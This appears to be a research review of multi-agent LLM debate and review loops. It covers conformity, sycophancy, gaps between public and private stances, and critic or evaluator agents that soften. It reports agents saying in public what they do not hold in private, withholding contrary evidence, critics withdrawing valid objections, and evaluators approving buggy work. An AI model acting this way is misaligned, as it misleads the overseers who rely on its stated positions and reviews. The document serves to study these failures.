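An agent that responds to reasoning may still be unable to tell good reasoning from bad. Hao and colleagues tested this in 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed likely to give way. They told the agent that its previous answer was the right one, then showed it one peer with a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when the peer gave no support for it and 64.8% when the peer also asserted that it was correct. Adoption rose to 78.2% when the peer added a reason with no real content, such as that the option "fits the overall context of the question", and to 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible but false argument about the question itself.

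Empty text was less persuasive to other models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted the wrong answer less often with the empty text (11.8%) than with no support (20.0%). But false arguments about the question raised adoption for every model, reaching 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. The arguments were also longer than the empty text, so their content may not explain the whole difference.

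The GPT-4o rates are especially hard to interpret because in 193 of the 500 cases, the wrong answer was the one GPT-4o had originally given, before the researchers told it otherwise. In some of those cases, it may have returned to its own view rather than given way to a peer.

To find out when agents make up their minds, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran debates among three copies of a small open model. They had each agent answer after reading its peers' messages but before writing any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the agents that went on to change their answer already gave the new one at this point, compared with 22.3% when agents reconsidered without peers. Llama and Gemma models showed the same pattern less strongly, at 52.4% and 48.5% with peers. Much of the reasoning agents write when they switch therefore seems to justify a choice they have already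 made.

The agents still seem to have responded to their peers' arguments. When Batra and colleagues showed Qwen either the peers' answers alone or their reasoning alone, the reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined effect. A worked solution often reveals its answer even without the last line, so 69% may be somewhat too high.

Agents were also influenced by who seemed to have written a message. They gave the same text more weight when it was labelled as their own earlier answer, and they trusted a peer with a good record on similar questions more than one described as a professor.

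Ideally, a prompt would make agents resist pressure but still accept good corrections. Hao and colleagues told agents not to change their answers just because others had chosen differently, and to switch only if they could name a concrete fault in their first answer. Among the 20% of cases where agents seemed most likely to switch, harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1. Accuracy did not measurably improve. The instruction seems to have made agents more stubborn in general without making them better at choosing when to yield.

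### Sycophancy and "disagreement collapse"

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, attribute much of the trouble to sycophancy between agents, meaning that agents agree too much and put harmony ahead of the task. They had two or three agents, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, debate questions from MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, for five rounds. The agents read each other's solutions as "additional advice".

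Their main measure is the disagreement collapse rate. It covers questions on which the agents disagreed at the start and at least one of them was right. If D is the number of such questions, and A is the number of those that end with every agent right, the rate is

1 − A/D.

With two agents and no judge, the rate was 55% to 63% on MMLU-Pro and 80% to 86% on CommonsenseQA, depending on the models. With three agents, it fell to between 27% and 37% on MMLU-Pro and between 43% and 52% on CommonsenseQA.

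These figures don't show how often agents gave way, because the collapse rate also counts disagreements that never ended. Suppose two agents begin with different answers to 100 questions, and one of them is right each time. After five rounds, both are right on 40 questions, both are wrong on 25, and they still disagree on 35. The collapse rate is 60%, but the agent with the right answer abandoned it on only 25 questions. On the 35 where they still disagree, one agent may have defended the right answer to the end, in which case the debate counts as a collapse because the other agent wouldn't give up a wrong answer.

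When a judge chose between two agents' answers, the rate was 36% to 46%. The judge has to pick one of the answers, so disagreement can't continue, and the rate measures only how often the judge picks wrongly. It is weak evidence of whether the debaters held their positions.

Yao and colleagues also measured how often agents abandoned a right answer during a disagreement, which is a closer measure of giving way. In the CommonsenseQA debates, this rate correlated strongly with a sycophancy score (0.90, where 1 would be perfect). To produce the score, GPT-5-mini read the discussion and rated each agent from 0 to 100, with instructions to look for agents that changed their responses to match others without independent reasoning. Agents that switch answers will tend to score high on both measures, and this overlap explains part of the correlation. The score also relies on the agents' written reasoning,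 which Batra and colleagues found often comes after the decision.

Yao and colleagues varied sycophancy directly by writing eight versions of each agent's instructions, ranging from a "troublemaker", told to be accurate even if that meant disagreeing, to a "peacemaker", told to say what other agents wanted to hear. Debates among peacemakers generally did worst. The best groups usually mixed the two types, and the best three-agent group on CommonsenseQA combined one peacemaker with two troublemakers. But when a Qwen agent debated a Llama agent on the same test, the pair did best when both were troublemakers.

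The case for mixing is weak because the differences were small. The 81 combinations of instructions for the Qwen and Llama pair scored between 79.0% and 82.1%, and the highest of so many scores is partly due to luck. A troublemaker's instructions also let it agree whenever it thought the other agent was right, so it wasn't required to oppose. The result is better evidence for telling agents to be honest than for telling them to disagree.

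Pressure can also come from the person asking the question. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) had six models discuss claims that a user wrongly believed, and accuracy fell over the rounds. The majority's final accuracy was 10.5 percentage points higher when each agent received a ranking of how readily its peers tended to agree with users. The experiment measures deference to the user, not to other agents, but it suggests that agents can discount a peer they know is too agreeable.

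### When discussion lowers accuracy

Giving way helps only if it leads agents to the right answer often enough, so accuracy has to be measured separately from conformity. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared the majority vote of three agents before and after two rounds of discussion. They ran ten groups, drawn from GPT-4o-mini and small Llama and Mistral models, on three tests each. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. The largest fall, from 40.0% to 28.0%, was in a group of one Llama agent and two weaker Mistral agents on MMLU, a general knowledge test. But the group with one agent of each kind improved on the same test, from 57.8% to 63.4%. Many of the other changes were small enough to be due to chance.

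More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than from wrong to right, and right agents were most likely to switch when nobody agreed with them. When Wynn and colleagues promised agents a payoff for every correct answer, harmful changes did not fall significantly and in many cases rose. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar problem with three copies of a small Qwen model grading answers. When the copies disagreed at first, wrong arguments swayed the one that was right in 35% to 40% of cases.

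Wynn and colleagues had no condition in which agents reconsidered alone, so they couldn't tell how much of the fall came from the discussion. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), a follow-up with different models and tests, added one. Ten copies of a small model answered each question and revised their answers twice, and a vote decided the final answer. The agents read one another's reasoning in one condition, reasoning about unrelated problems in another, and only their own previous answer in a third. The questions came from GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with awkward numbers, and from difficult MMLU subjects.

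| Test and model | Single answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU, Qwen | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU, Ministral | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU, Llama | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

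In all six comparisons, agents that revised alone did better than agents that debated, though the differences for Llama could be chance. Debate also used more than twice as many tokens, the units of text a model processes. Debate often looks much better when it is compared with a single answer instead.

Ministral's result on GSM-Hard shows that debate can lower accuracy without making agents conform. Its agents abandoned 70% of their correct answers after reading their peers' messages, but adopted the most common answer only 26.5% of the time. They also agreed with one another less after debating than after revising alone. The long messages seem to have disrupted their arithmetic rather than persuaded them.

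In Hao and colleagues' experiment, discussion made individual answers more accurate but not the majority vote. On the contested questions, agents were right 42.2% of the time after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after reading their peers' reasoning. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions, though sharing reasoning used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading peers' reasoning changed the vote from wrong to right on 107 questions and from right to wrong on another 107. The vote also stays the same if three of five agents are right and persuade the other two, even though individual accuracy rises from 60% to 100%.

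Agreement reached through discussion is also weaker evidence than it looks. In Batra and colleagues' debates, accuracy was about one percentage point above the initial vote for two models, with an inconclusive gain for the third. All three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often than when they reconsidered alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 points. To measure how far the agents' errors coincided, Batra and colleagues calculated how many independent voters three agents were worth:

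n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. The group is worth three independent voters if the agents' errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), and one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, the group was worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after the agents reconsidered alone. An overseer who counts three agreeing agents as three independent opinions after such a debate would greatly overestimate how much their agreement shows.

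Most of these models are small or older, but one recent result is similar. In *Multi-Agent Debate and Visual Information Extraction for SeePhys Pro*, Kwak, Jo and colleagues (2026) combined GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to win a physics competition. On 200 text-only problems, choosing among the models' independent answers raised accuracy from 72.0% to 79.5%, and further rounds produced no net gain. However, this was hardly a test of argument, because the models saw only solutions that had passed a filter and never rebutted one another.

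Debate may work better when agents engage more directly with each other's solutions. In *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026), Bao, Du and colleagues had each of four Qwen agents write advice on every other agent's solution, supporting it, correcting it or asking a question, before any agent revised. Compared with ordinary multi-agent debate, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 29.6% to 34.8% on competition mathematics, from 52.9% to 56.7% on graduate-level science, and from 76.5% to 78.0% on a test of common misconceptions. Giving agents the same general debating instructions without the advice produced smaller gains. The main comparison was with ordinary debate rather than with agents revising alone, but the method also did better in further tests that controlled for the number of model calls. This is the best evidence here that agents can make good use of one another's reasons when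 those reasons address their specific mistakes.

### What carries over to assigned sides

These rates of switching don't carry over to debates between two agents with assigned positions. GPT-4o changed 37.0% of its answers when it had no peers, but it was free to reconsider them, unlike a debater with an assigned position. A debate between two agents also has no majority, so the high rates at which lone agents gave way to four peers are a poor guide to how a debater responds to one opponent.

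The split into harmful and helpful changes doesn't work for assigned positions either, because a debater that gives up a wrong answer it was assigned to defend has corrected an error but also abandoned its role. Bao and colleagues make a related objection to fixed adversarial roles, which is that such roles guarantee opposition whether or not the evidence warrants it.

The method of comparison does carry over to debates. To find out whether an opponent's argument made a debater soften, researchers could have the debater write its next speech three times, once seeing only its own earlier speeches, once seeing a bare restatement of the opponent's position, and once seeing the opponent's full argument. If it drops an objection all three times, the opponent's argument isn't the cause. If it drops the objection only after seeing the full argument, the researchers would still need to check whether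 the argument was sound, since plausible false arguments swayed every model that Hao and colleagues tested.

A debater's own explanation of why it conceded can't replace this comparison. It may write that its opponent's third point was convincing when it was already going to concede before it wrote about that point. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) found signs of the original premise inside models that had publicly adopted the majority's answer.

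## Whether a stated position matches a private one

Two debaters are often copies of one model and would usually give the same answer to the judge's question if asked separately. When a protocol assigns them opposite sides, one of them is therefore probably arguing for an answer it would not give in private. A defender of debate can reply that lawyers routinely do the same, but the private position may still matter if it shifts what the agent says in the debate, or if an agent argues less well against an opponent it privately agrees with.

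### Partisans played by one model

Early evidence of such a pull came from simulated political debates. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, each with their party's views, and then play these characters in debates about gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Before the debate and after every round, the agents rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10, outside the conversation. A third agent, described only as "an American", showed how the model answered without an assigned party.

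The partisans moved towards the third agent's ratings, mostly in the first round. On the three topics where that agent leaned Democratic, the Republican moved the most. The partisans moved the same way when the third agent took no part. Even two Republican agents talking to each other became more moderate, although people who discuss politics with their own side tend to become more extreme. Persuasion by an opponent can't explain that change, because neither agent had one.

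Taubenfeld and colleagues then altered the model itself. They had a Republican agent answer 100 political questions 20 times each and trained the open model Mistral 7B on the 2,000 answers. The debaters kept their life stories, but all of them now rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. Training on Democratic answers had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that a model's own leaning shapes the roles it plays, but weaker evidence that a hidden opinion works against the role, because training on one party's answers can change what a model writes in any role. The models are also old, though the newer ones that Ko and Geiping tested without assigned sides also settled at levels of their own.

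### On and off the record

The July 2026 study *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* compared public and private answers in ten more recent models. Two copies of a model spent five rounds discussing a decision, such as whether to submit a manuscript. Their jobs gave one agent reasons for caution and the other reasons to go ahead, but nobody told them to take a side. On each turn, an agent answered privately and then publicly, and its partner saw only the public answer.

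The researchers then made one agent depend on the other, for example through past support or an upcoming evaluation. The dependent agent's public and off-the-record answers took different sides in 39.9% of turns, up from 2.8% without the added relationship. Its partner's answers differed in 0.6% of turns. When the added relationship supported the dependent agent's original role instead, that agent's answers differed in 0.5% of turns, so extra background alone doesn't explain the gap. In a discussion about a promotion, one agent wrote off the record that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum" although it still found the evidence for promotion insufficient.

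The models varied widely in how often the dependent agent took its partner's side when it expected to need the partner later, as the table shows.

| Model | Agreed in public | Agreed off the record | The two answers differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.3% | 6.7% | 90.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.0% | 26.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
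| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.7% | 26.7% | 21.3% |

A model whose public and private positions match can still give in to its partner. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite never contradicted itself, but it took its partner's side in a third of turns, both in public and in private. DeepSeek V3.2 agreed with its partner more often in private than in public.

That last pattern is much stronger in *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), in which ten copies of a model discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. Up to three copies, the attackers, kept asserting a false answer, and the rest had no assigned side. With three attackers, the other agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. For example, one agent had already answered in private that the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies, which is false, but in the chat it only asked why so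 many others had heard Amsterdam. The 19.7% figure may be somewhat low because the judge model that labelled the messages could miss an implied endorsement.

An opposer that sounds doubtful may therefore have already adopted the other side's answer. Even agents that still gave the true answer in private publicly rejected the false one in only 61.9% of their turns, though nobody had assigned them to object.

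### What a private answer can show

Asking a model for its private stance is an imperfect way to measure that stance, because the prompt also affects the answer. The off-the-record study says that its confidential answers do not directly measure belief. A prompt that describes a career risk and then promises confidentiality may also lead the model to imitate the many stories in which people speak more freely in private.

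The wording of the question also matters. Huang and colleagues first asked agents to answer from their knowledge and the discussion, so the agents might have just summarized the chat. When the same agents were asked for their own view at the same point, the share giving the false answer at the end fell from 58.8% to 53.1%. It fell by 15 points for Gemma and hardly changed for Mistral. Most of the false answers therefore remained under the new wording, but the agents could still see the recent conversation when they replied.

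Sometimes the experimenter supplies the private stance. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) told 16 of 20 agents that they privately opposed a policy and wanted to fit in. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of them went along with the policy in public. The "private" belief was an instruction, so the experiment shows which of two instructions the agents followed. When YS removed the wish to fit in and the hint that everyone else agreed, the rate was still 52% to 92%, but YS counted neutral remarks as going along.

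Ni and Zou examined models' internal activity instead of asking them. Their questions had an unstated middle step. For instance, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model must first identify the country as Spain. Scripted peers all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. Ni and Zou measured how often the middle step was among the 100 words or word fragments that the agent's internal activity pointed to most strongly as it began its reply, then subtracted the rate for an unrelated entity. Among agents that gave in to their peers, the difference was 0.85 for a small Qwen model, 0.22 for a larger one, 0.24 for Gemma and 0.03 for Llama. Some agents were therefore still working out the middle step of the answer they had dropped, which Ni and Zou distinguish from believing that answer.

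In one of their controls, a coordinator told the agents to report a particular wrong answer whatever they believed. The models had scored between 0.48 and 0.79 when answering alone, but the score fell to 0.25 for the small Qwen model and to 0.04 or less for the other three. An agent told what to say may not work out its own answer at all. If so, a debater with an assigned side may have no private stance until somebody asks for one.

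### Choosing and defending a side

Carro and colleagues measured the debaters' private stances before the debates. They asked four models 300 questions that have no correct answer, five times each, and took each model's most common answer to a question as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any model changed its answer, which left 145. This rewording check shows that the remaining answers were stable, but Carro and colleagues call it a relatively weak test of belief.

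The models were more likely to side with a judge who disagreed with them when they were given a description of that judge. In one case, the model had put duty above revenge, and the judge was described as vindictive and in favour of vigilante justice. Without a description, the models rarely switched sides, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often without an opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often with one.

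In open debate, the side a debater chooses is a fair guide to its private answer only if the debater knows nothing about the judge's leanings.

To measure persuasiveness, Carro and colleagues gave the debaters ratings like those of chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Each model received one rating for defending its own view and another for arguing against it, and the first was higher for all four.

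The judge may explain part of that result. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged each question 24 times in debates where both sides wrote at once, and on average 84.5% of its verdicts on a question favoured the same side, regardless of who was arguing. If the judge shared many of the debaters' views, a debater defending its own view usually had the easier case. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, found this kind of bias across models: judges scored a bare assertion that matched their training higher than a well-made argument against it, even when told to assess only the rhetoric.

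GPT-5 rated arguments against a model's own view higher than arguments for it, including on their use of evidence. This result is harder to dismiss, because if GPT-5 shared the debaters' views, its bias should have favored arguments for those views. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, but they doubt that the comparison applies to models.

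The debaters were also told never to concede, so the experiment shows how well a model argues against its own view, but not whether it would keep doing so if it could stop.

### Does an advocate have to believe its case?

A judge needs a good case for each side, and an advocate can supply one without believing it. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 made human judges more accurate, even though both copies probably had the same private position on many of the questions.

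A debater that comes to believe its assigned case may be slow to notice that its opponent has answered it, and so may fail to resign when it should. The American Economic Association describes a 2022 study of human debating competitions that assigned sides at random. Before debaters learned their sides, both groups were equally likely to accept a factual claim that favoured the motion. Fifteen minutes into their preparation, those arguing for the motion had become more convinced of the claim.

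Advocates who disbelieve their assigned position may search less hard for flaws, which is a reason not to rely on them. In the footbridge example, suppose that both agents privately think the bridge is safe, but an old maintenance log records a crack in one pier. The opposer can satisfy its instructions by repeating that nobody has measured the piers. If it never opens the log, the judge never learns of the crack. If the bridge really were safe, a weak search would do little harm because there would be no crack to find. Private agreement therefore does the most harm when both agents share a mistake, which is also when the judge most needs the debate to reveal it.

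In larger groups, what agents privately accept can decide whether a mistake lasts. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model a group in which a few agents have the right answer and the majority is wrong. An agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway with probability c. Having done so, it comes to hold that answer privately with probability a. Let γ be the net rate at which open dissent moves agents towards the right answer. Each round then multiplies the number of agents that privately hold the right answer by

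1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The number grows only if this is greater than 1, which means

c < γ / (γ + a).

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the group can recover as long as agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time. If agents never come to believe what they say (a = 0), the group can recover at any rate below 100%. Going along in public is therefore much less damaging when agents privately keep their own answers. The threshold requires each agent to see at least three others, so it doesn't apply to a debate between two agents.

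None of these experiments directly measures how hard an agent searches for objections. The closest measure is Carro and colleagues' score for how attacking an argument is. When GPT-5 compared two arguments by the same model, it judged the one defending the model's own view less attacking in about 54% of cases. Models therefore attacked slightly more when arguing against their own view, which is mild evidence against the worry. However, an argument can score as attacking just by referring to the opponent, even if it identifies no real flaw.

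The nearest evidence on the other side comes from Mansuri and colleagues, who gave agents private clues that led to the right answer only when combined, and let each agent share at most one clue per round. Reasoning models shared clues that supported their own answer and withheld those that contradicted it. An agent's private answer can therefore affect which objections the others hear. But the agents already had the clues and nobody had assigned them to oppose anything, so the experiment measured what they disclosed, not what they looked for.

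Researchers could directly measure how much debaters search a long document before they write. They would plant equally serious flaws in the document's case for each side and record which passages the debaters opened. Comparing the same model when it argued for and against its own answer would then show whether it searches less when it doesn't believe the position it is defending.

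## Whether critics and red-team agents stay critical

Findings about debaters don't automatically extend to critics. A debater defends an answer, whereas a critic or red-team agent carries out a task, such as looking for faults in a piece of code. A critic that finds no faults does its job by approving the code. How often critics end up agreeing with authors therefore shows little about whether they stay critical, because a good critic will always agree once the author has fixed every fault.

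### Where a critic can soften

In a typical review loop, an author agent submits work and a critic lists objections. The author answers each one by changing the work or arguing that it needs no change. The critic then decides which objections to keep. The loop ends when no objections remain or the agents reach a limit on rounds.

The critic may withdraw a valid objection after a confident reply that doesn't address it. It may also lower its standard, for example by asking for a test of every function and then accepting a test of one. Or it may start helping with the work, proposing features and wording until it is reviewing its own suggestions.

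Withdrawing an objection counts as softening only if the author hasn't resolved it, so researchers have to judge the author's reply separately from the critic's reaction. The judge model in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) labels each of a critic's demands as answered, conceded, partly met or dropped by the author. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a test built from published peer reviews, in which a model decides whether the author resolved each concern. Some of the reviewers say they are satisfied, but the model is told not to treat that as proof that a concern was resolved. Both methods assess authors, but researchers could compare the labels with the critic's next message and count how many unresolved objections the critic withdrew.

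### Two agents that had to agree on a review

In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) studied a critic that checks another agent's code review. A main agent writes code, a reviewer looks for bugs, and a fresh critic says which reported bugs are real and what bugs the reviewer missed. The reviewer and critic exchange messages for up to five rounds while the code stays unchanged. The main agent then edits the code, and the review starts again on the new version. The process ends if the reviewer and critic agree immediately that the code has no flaws. All agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

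Qiu and Gill compared this design with reviewers that work separately, including MARS, an existing method in which three reviewers report to a fourth agent. One test used 105 programming problems. In another, the agents only wrote reviews of 100 real pull requests (proposed changes to software).

| Method | Reviewing agents | Programming problems solved | Review score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1 | 77% | 0.495 |
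| Two separate reviewers | 2 | 75% | 0.503 |
| MARS | 4 | 82% | 0.501 |
| Adversarial Review | 2 | 87% | 0.457 |
| Adversarial Review with an evidence rule | 2 | not tested | 0.533 |

On the programming problems, two agents that talked to each other did better than four agents that didn't. The difference is about five problems out of 105, and MARS also stopped after two rounds of review, so this is only modest evidence that the conversation itself helped.

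On the pull requests, the same design came last. The review score, called F1, combines the share P of an agent's comments that match a human reviewer's with the share R of the human comments that the agent found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The conversation could make a review worse. In one case, the reviewer approved a change, but the critic pointed out a bug that Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied with a general argument about the file and cited no code. The critic gave in, and the final review left out the bug, which MARS caught. In another case, the critic endorsed all of the reviewer's tentative concerns and added a speculative one of its own. The judge model marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

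Qiu and Gill then changed the prompts. The critic now had to agree, cite code to disagree, or raise a concern that it couldn't support with code. If it raised a concern, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed or refuted it, instead of just replying confidently. The score rose from 0.457 to 0.533. But they developed the rule by studying failures on the same benchmark, so the gain might be smaller on new pull requests. They also didn't count how often critics gave in before and after the change, so the higher score doesn't directly show that critics gave in less often.

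In one case from a third test, on 500 real software issues, the reviewer and critic expanded the work. The task was to add one option to a program that writes tables. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a separate reading function, and the critic didn't dismiss the question as irrelevant. The main agent added a new reading function and removed an existing setting, and its patch failed the tests. In another case, the critic noticed at once that the reviewer was treating a symptom instead of the cause, which led to the only patch that passed. Overall, the method solved 75.2% of the issues, compared with 71.6% for an agent working without review, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens.

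### Sound and unsound objections

Critics also raise bad objections, which an exchange with the author can remove. In *DIAGPaper*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for weaknesses in scientific papers. Each reviewer agent examines one aspect of a paper, and an author agent contests each criticism for up to three rounds with evidence from the text. The system discards criticisms that score below 0.4 for validity and supporting evidence. For one paper, it reduced 36 criticisms to 14. It discarded a complaint that the paper hadn't tried other training methods, for example, because the paper had explained its choice and tested it.

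On average, the system kept about 40% of criticisms. When Zou and colleagues removed the author agent, the system's F1 score against criticisms that senior human reviewers considered valid fell from 50.2 to 45.2, on a scale of 0 to 100. Dropping objections therefore made the reviews better. It didn't make them lenient, since the system's most common error in a small human evaluation was demanding too much of a paper. However, the author agent supplies the ratings of validity and evidence, so a biased author agent could get sound objections removed.

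The number of rounds matters because every reply gives the critic another chance to withdraw. Suppose a critic keeps a sound objection with probability s after each reply and an unsound one with probability u. If each reply has the same effect, the probabilities of keeping them through n replies are

sⁿ and uⁿ.

With s = 0.9 and u = 0.5, 73% of sound objections and 13% of unsound ones survive three replies. After five replies, the figures are 59% and 3%. The last two replies remove 14% of the original sound objections but only 9% of the unsound ones, so a critic that started with equal numbers of each would have done better to stop at three. Real replies probably vary in their effect. Zou and colleagues found that most disagreements settled within two or three rounds.

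AI reviewers also raise their scores when the author offers no evidence. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 score 100 conference papers, then answered their criticisms confidently but without new evidence. More than 80% of scores rose and none fell, with an average increase of 0.53 points out of 10 across all papers. Human reviewers at the same conference change their scores less often. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites an analysis in which 17% to 23% of human scores rose after authors replied and 75% to 81% stayed the same. The comparison is rough because many of the AI increases must have been smaller than one point, while the most common human change was from 5 to 6.

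It is harder to tell whether critics lower their standards over several revisions. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), language models reviewed papers, then reviewed the rejected ones again after revision. On the second review, average scores rose from 5.66 to 6.02 for human-written papers and from 5.79 to 6.09 for papers written by a language model. The papers may have improved, or the reviewers may have rewarded authors for following their advice. Some increase was also likely by chance, because only papers with low first scores were reviewed again. The reviewers did keep some standard, since they still hadn't accepted 5% of the human-written papers after five rounds of revision. Resubmitting some papers unchanged would show how much of the increase came from the reviewers.

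### Keeping the critic apart

Critics may give way less often if designers keep them out of the conversation. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) provides the best measured support for this. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions and then read another model's reasoning for a different answer. They adopted the new answer 56.1% of the time when the reasoning came as a user's reply, and 43.6% of the time when a separate request showed both answers side by side.

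Models that had been right abandoned their answer in 45% of cases in the conversational version and 31% in the side-by-side version. Models that had been wrong accepted the correction in 66% and 56% of cases, respectively. The side-by-side version therefore prevented more harmful changes than helpful ones. GPT-4o mini, however, gave way more often in the side-by-side version.

The wording of the reply had a larger effect. Models adopted the new answer 84.5% of the time when a user wrote what the answer "should be", compared with 24.1% when a formal message asked them to assess the same bare answer. Some models may have taken the first version as an instruction.

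These results suggest having a fresh agent judge whether each reply answers the objection, instead of asking the original critic whether it is satisfied. But the models were defending their own answers against challenges from a user. A critic whose job is to object might maintain its objections longer against another agent.

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) instead separates the critic from the author's sources. A composer agent writes a document from a set of sources, and a corroborator agent checks its claims against them. A critic agent then scores the document out of 100 for clarity and completeness. The critic has no tool for retrieving the sources, so no instruction or argument can make it consult them. Waites argues that a reader who knows the evidence exists may overlook a gap in the text. But the separation is incomplete because the critic can open feedback files, including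 the corroborator's reports.

Across 474 projects, the corroborator judged 52% of 733 documents to contain at least one unsupported claim. Random verdicts would also split about evenly, so the split alone doesn't establish the genuine quality control that Waites infers from it. Nobody independently checked the verdicts as a whole. The critic's scores rose by an average of 24.9 points between the first and last drafts, which could mean that the drafts improved or that the critic became more lenient. Successful projects also had to end with high scores, because drafts went back for revision until they scored at least 85.

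The system did hold firm in some cases. The corroborator rejected six consecutive attempts to describe the system's own features because the drafts claimed more than the documentation supported. In another project, the composer had to write a literature review from a list of search results, which was impossible to do honestly. The corroborator rejected two drafts, and the critic scored a plain list of the papers at 28 points. When the composer refused to invent a review and proposed four alternatives, the critic scored that response at 85. Refusing was the right choice, but the critic had stopped asking for the review it was supposed to assess.

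None of this shows that keeping the agents apart caused the good results, because Waites did not compare them with results from a critic that could see the sources. Waites leaves that experiment to future work.

### A manager agent and a software tester

In the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had a manager agent called Seymour Cash supervise Claudius, an agent that ran small shops in the company's offices. The manager set sales targets and was supposed to stop Claudius from giving away discounts and free goods. In one message, the manager said it had to approve every financial decision and banned profit margins below 50%.

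Seymour Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The two agents sometimes talked through the night, and their messages drifted from business to "eternal transcendence". More forceful prompts eventually reduced the rambling.

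The high approval rate doesn't prove that the manager softened, because many requests may have been reasonable and Anthropic gives no figures for how approvals changed over time. Both agents also ran on the same model and shared its blind spots, so the manager could approve a bad idea without having softened. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions months later at a fixed price, the manager approved it because neither agent knew that US law bans such contracts.

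An evaluator can also dismiss problems it has correctly identified. In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described building applications with one agent that wrote the software and another that tested it by clicking through it like a user. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, decided they were minor and approved the work. It also tended to test superficially. Rajasekaran read its logs for judgments he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds, the evaluator was reasonably strict, though it still missed bugs in less obvious features. He found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the coding agent criticise its own work.

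Before each stage, the two agents negotiated what would count as finished. One stage had 27 criteria. The evaluator failed any stage that fell below a set threshold. Written criteria make it harder for an evaluator to lower its standard later, but negotiating them gives the other agent a chance to lower it first. In a later run with a newer model, the evaluator tested the whole application at the end instead. In its second round of feedback, it still reported that the recording button captured no sound.

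Rajasekaran's method requires someone to read the logs. An automatic alternative might use the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own words. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, tested this on pairs of agents that graded work against a rubric. They measured how well confidence separated reasoning with a serious failure from reasoning without one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confidence scored 0.804 for the agent that built the argument but only 0.634 for the auditor, so low confidence is a weak warning that a critic's reasoning has failed.

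A group can also reach the wrong conclusion even when one member has the decisive objection. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36%, although single agents with all the facts were nearly always right. Human groups often fail such tests because members never mention what only they know, or don't press it once a consensus has formed. The agents' votes alone don't show which of these happened. None of the agents had been told to act as a critic, so the experiment doesn't show whether assigning that role would have helped.

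### Red-team agents over many turns

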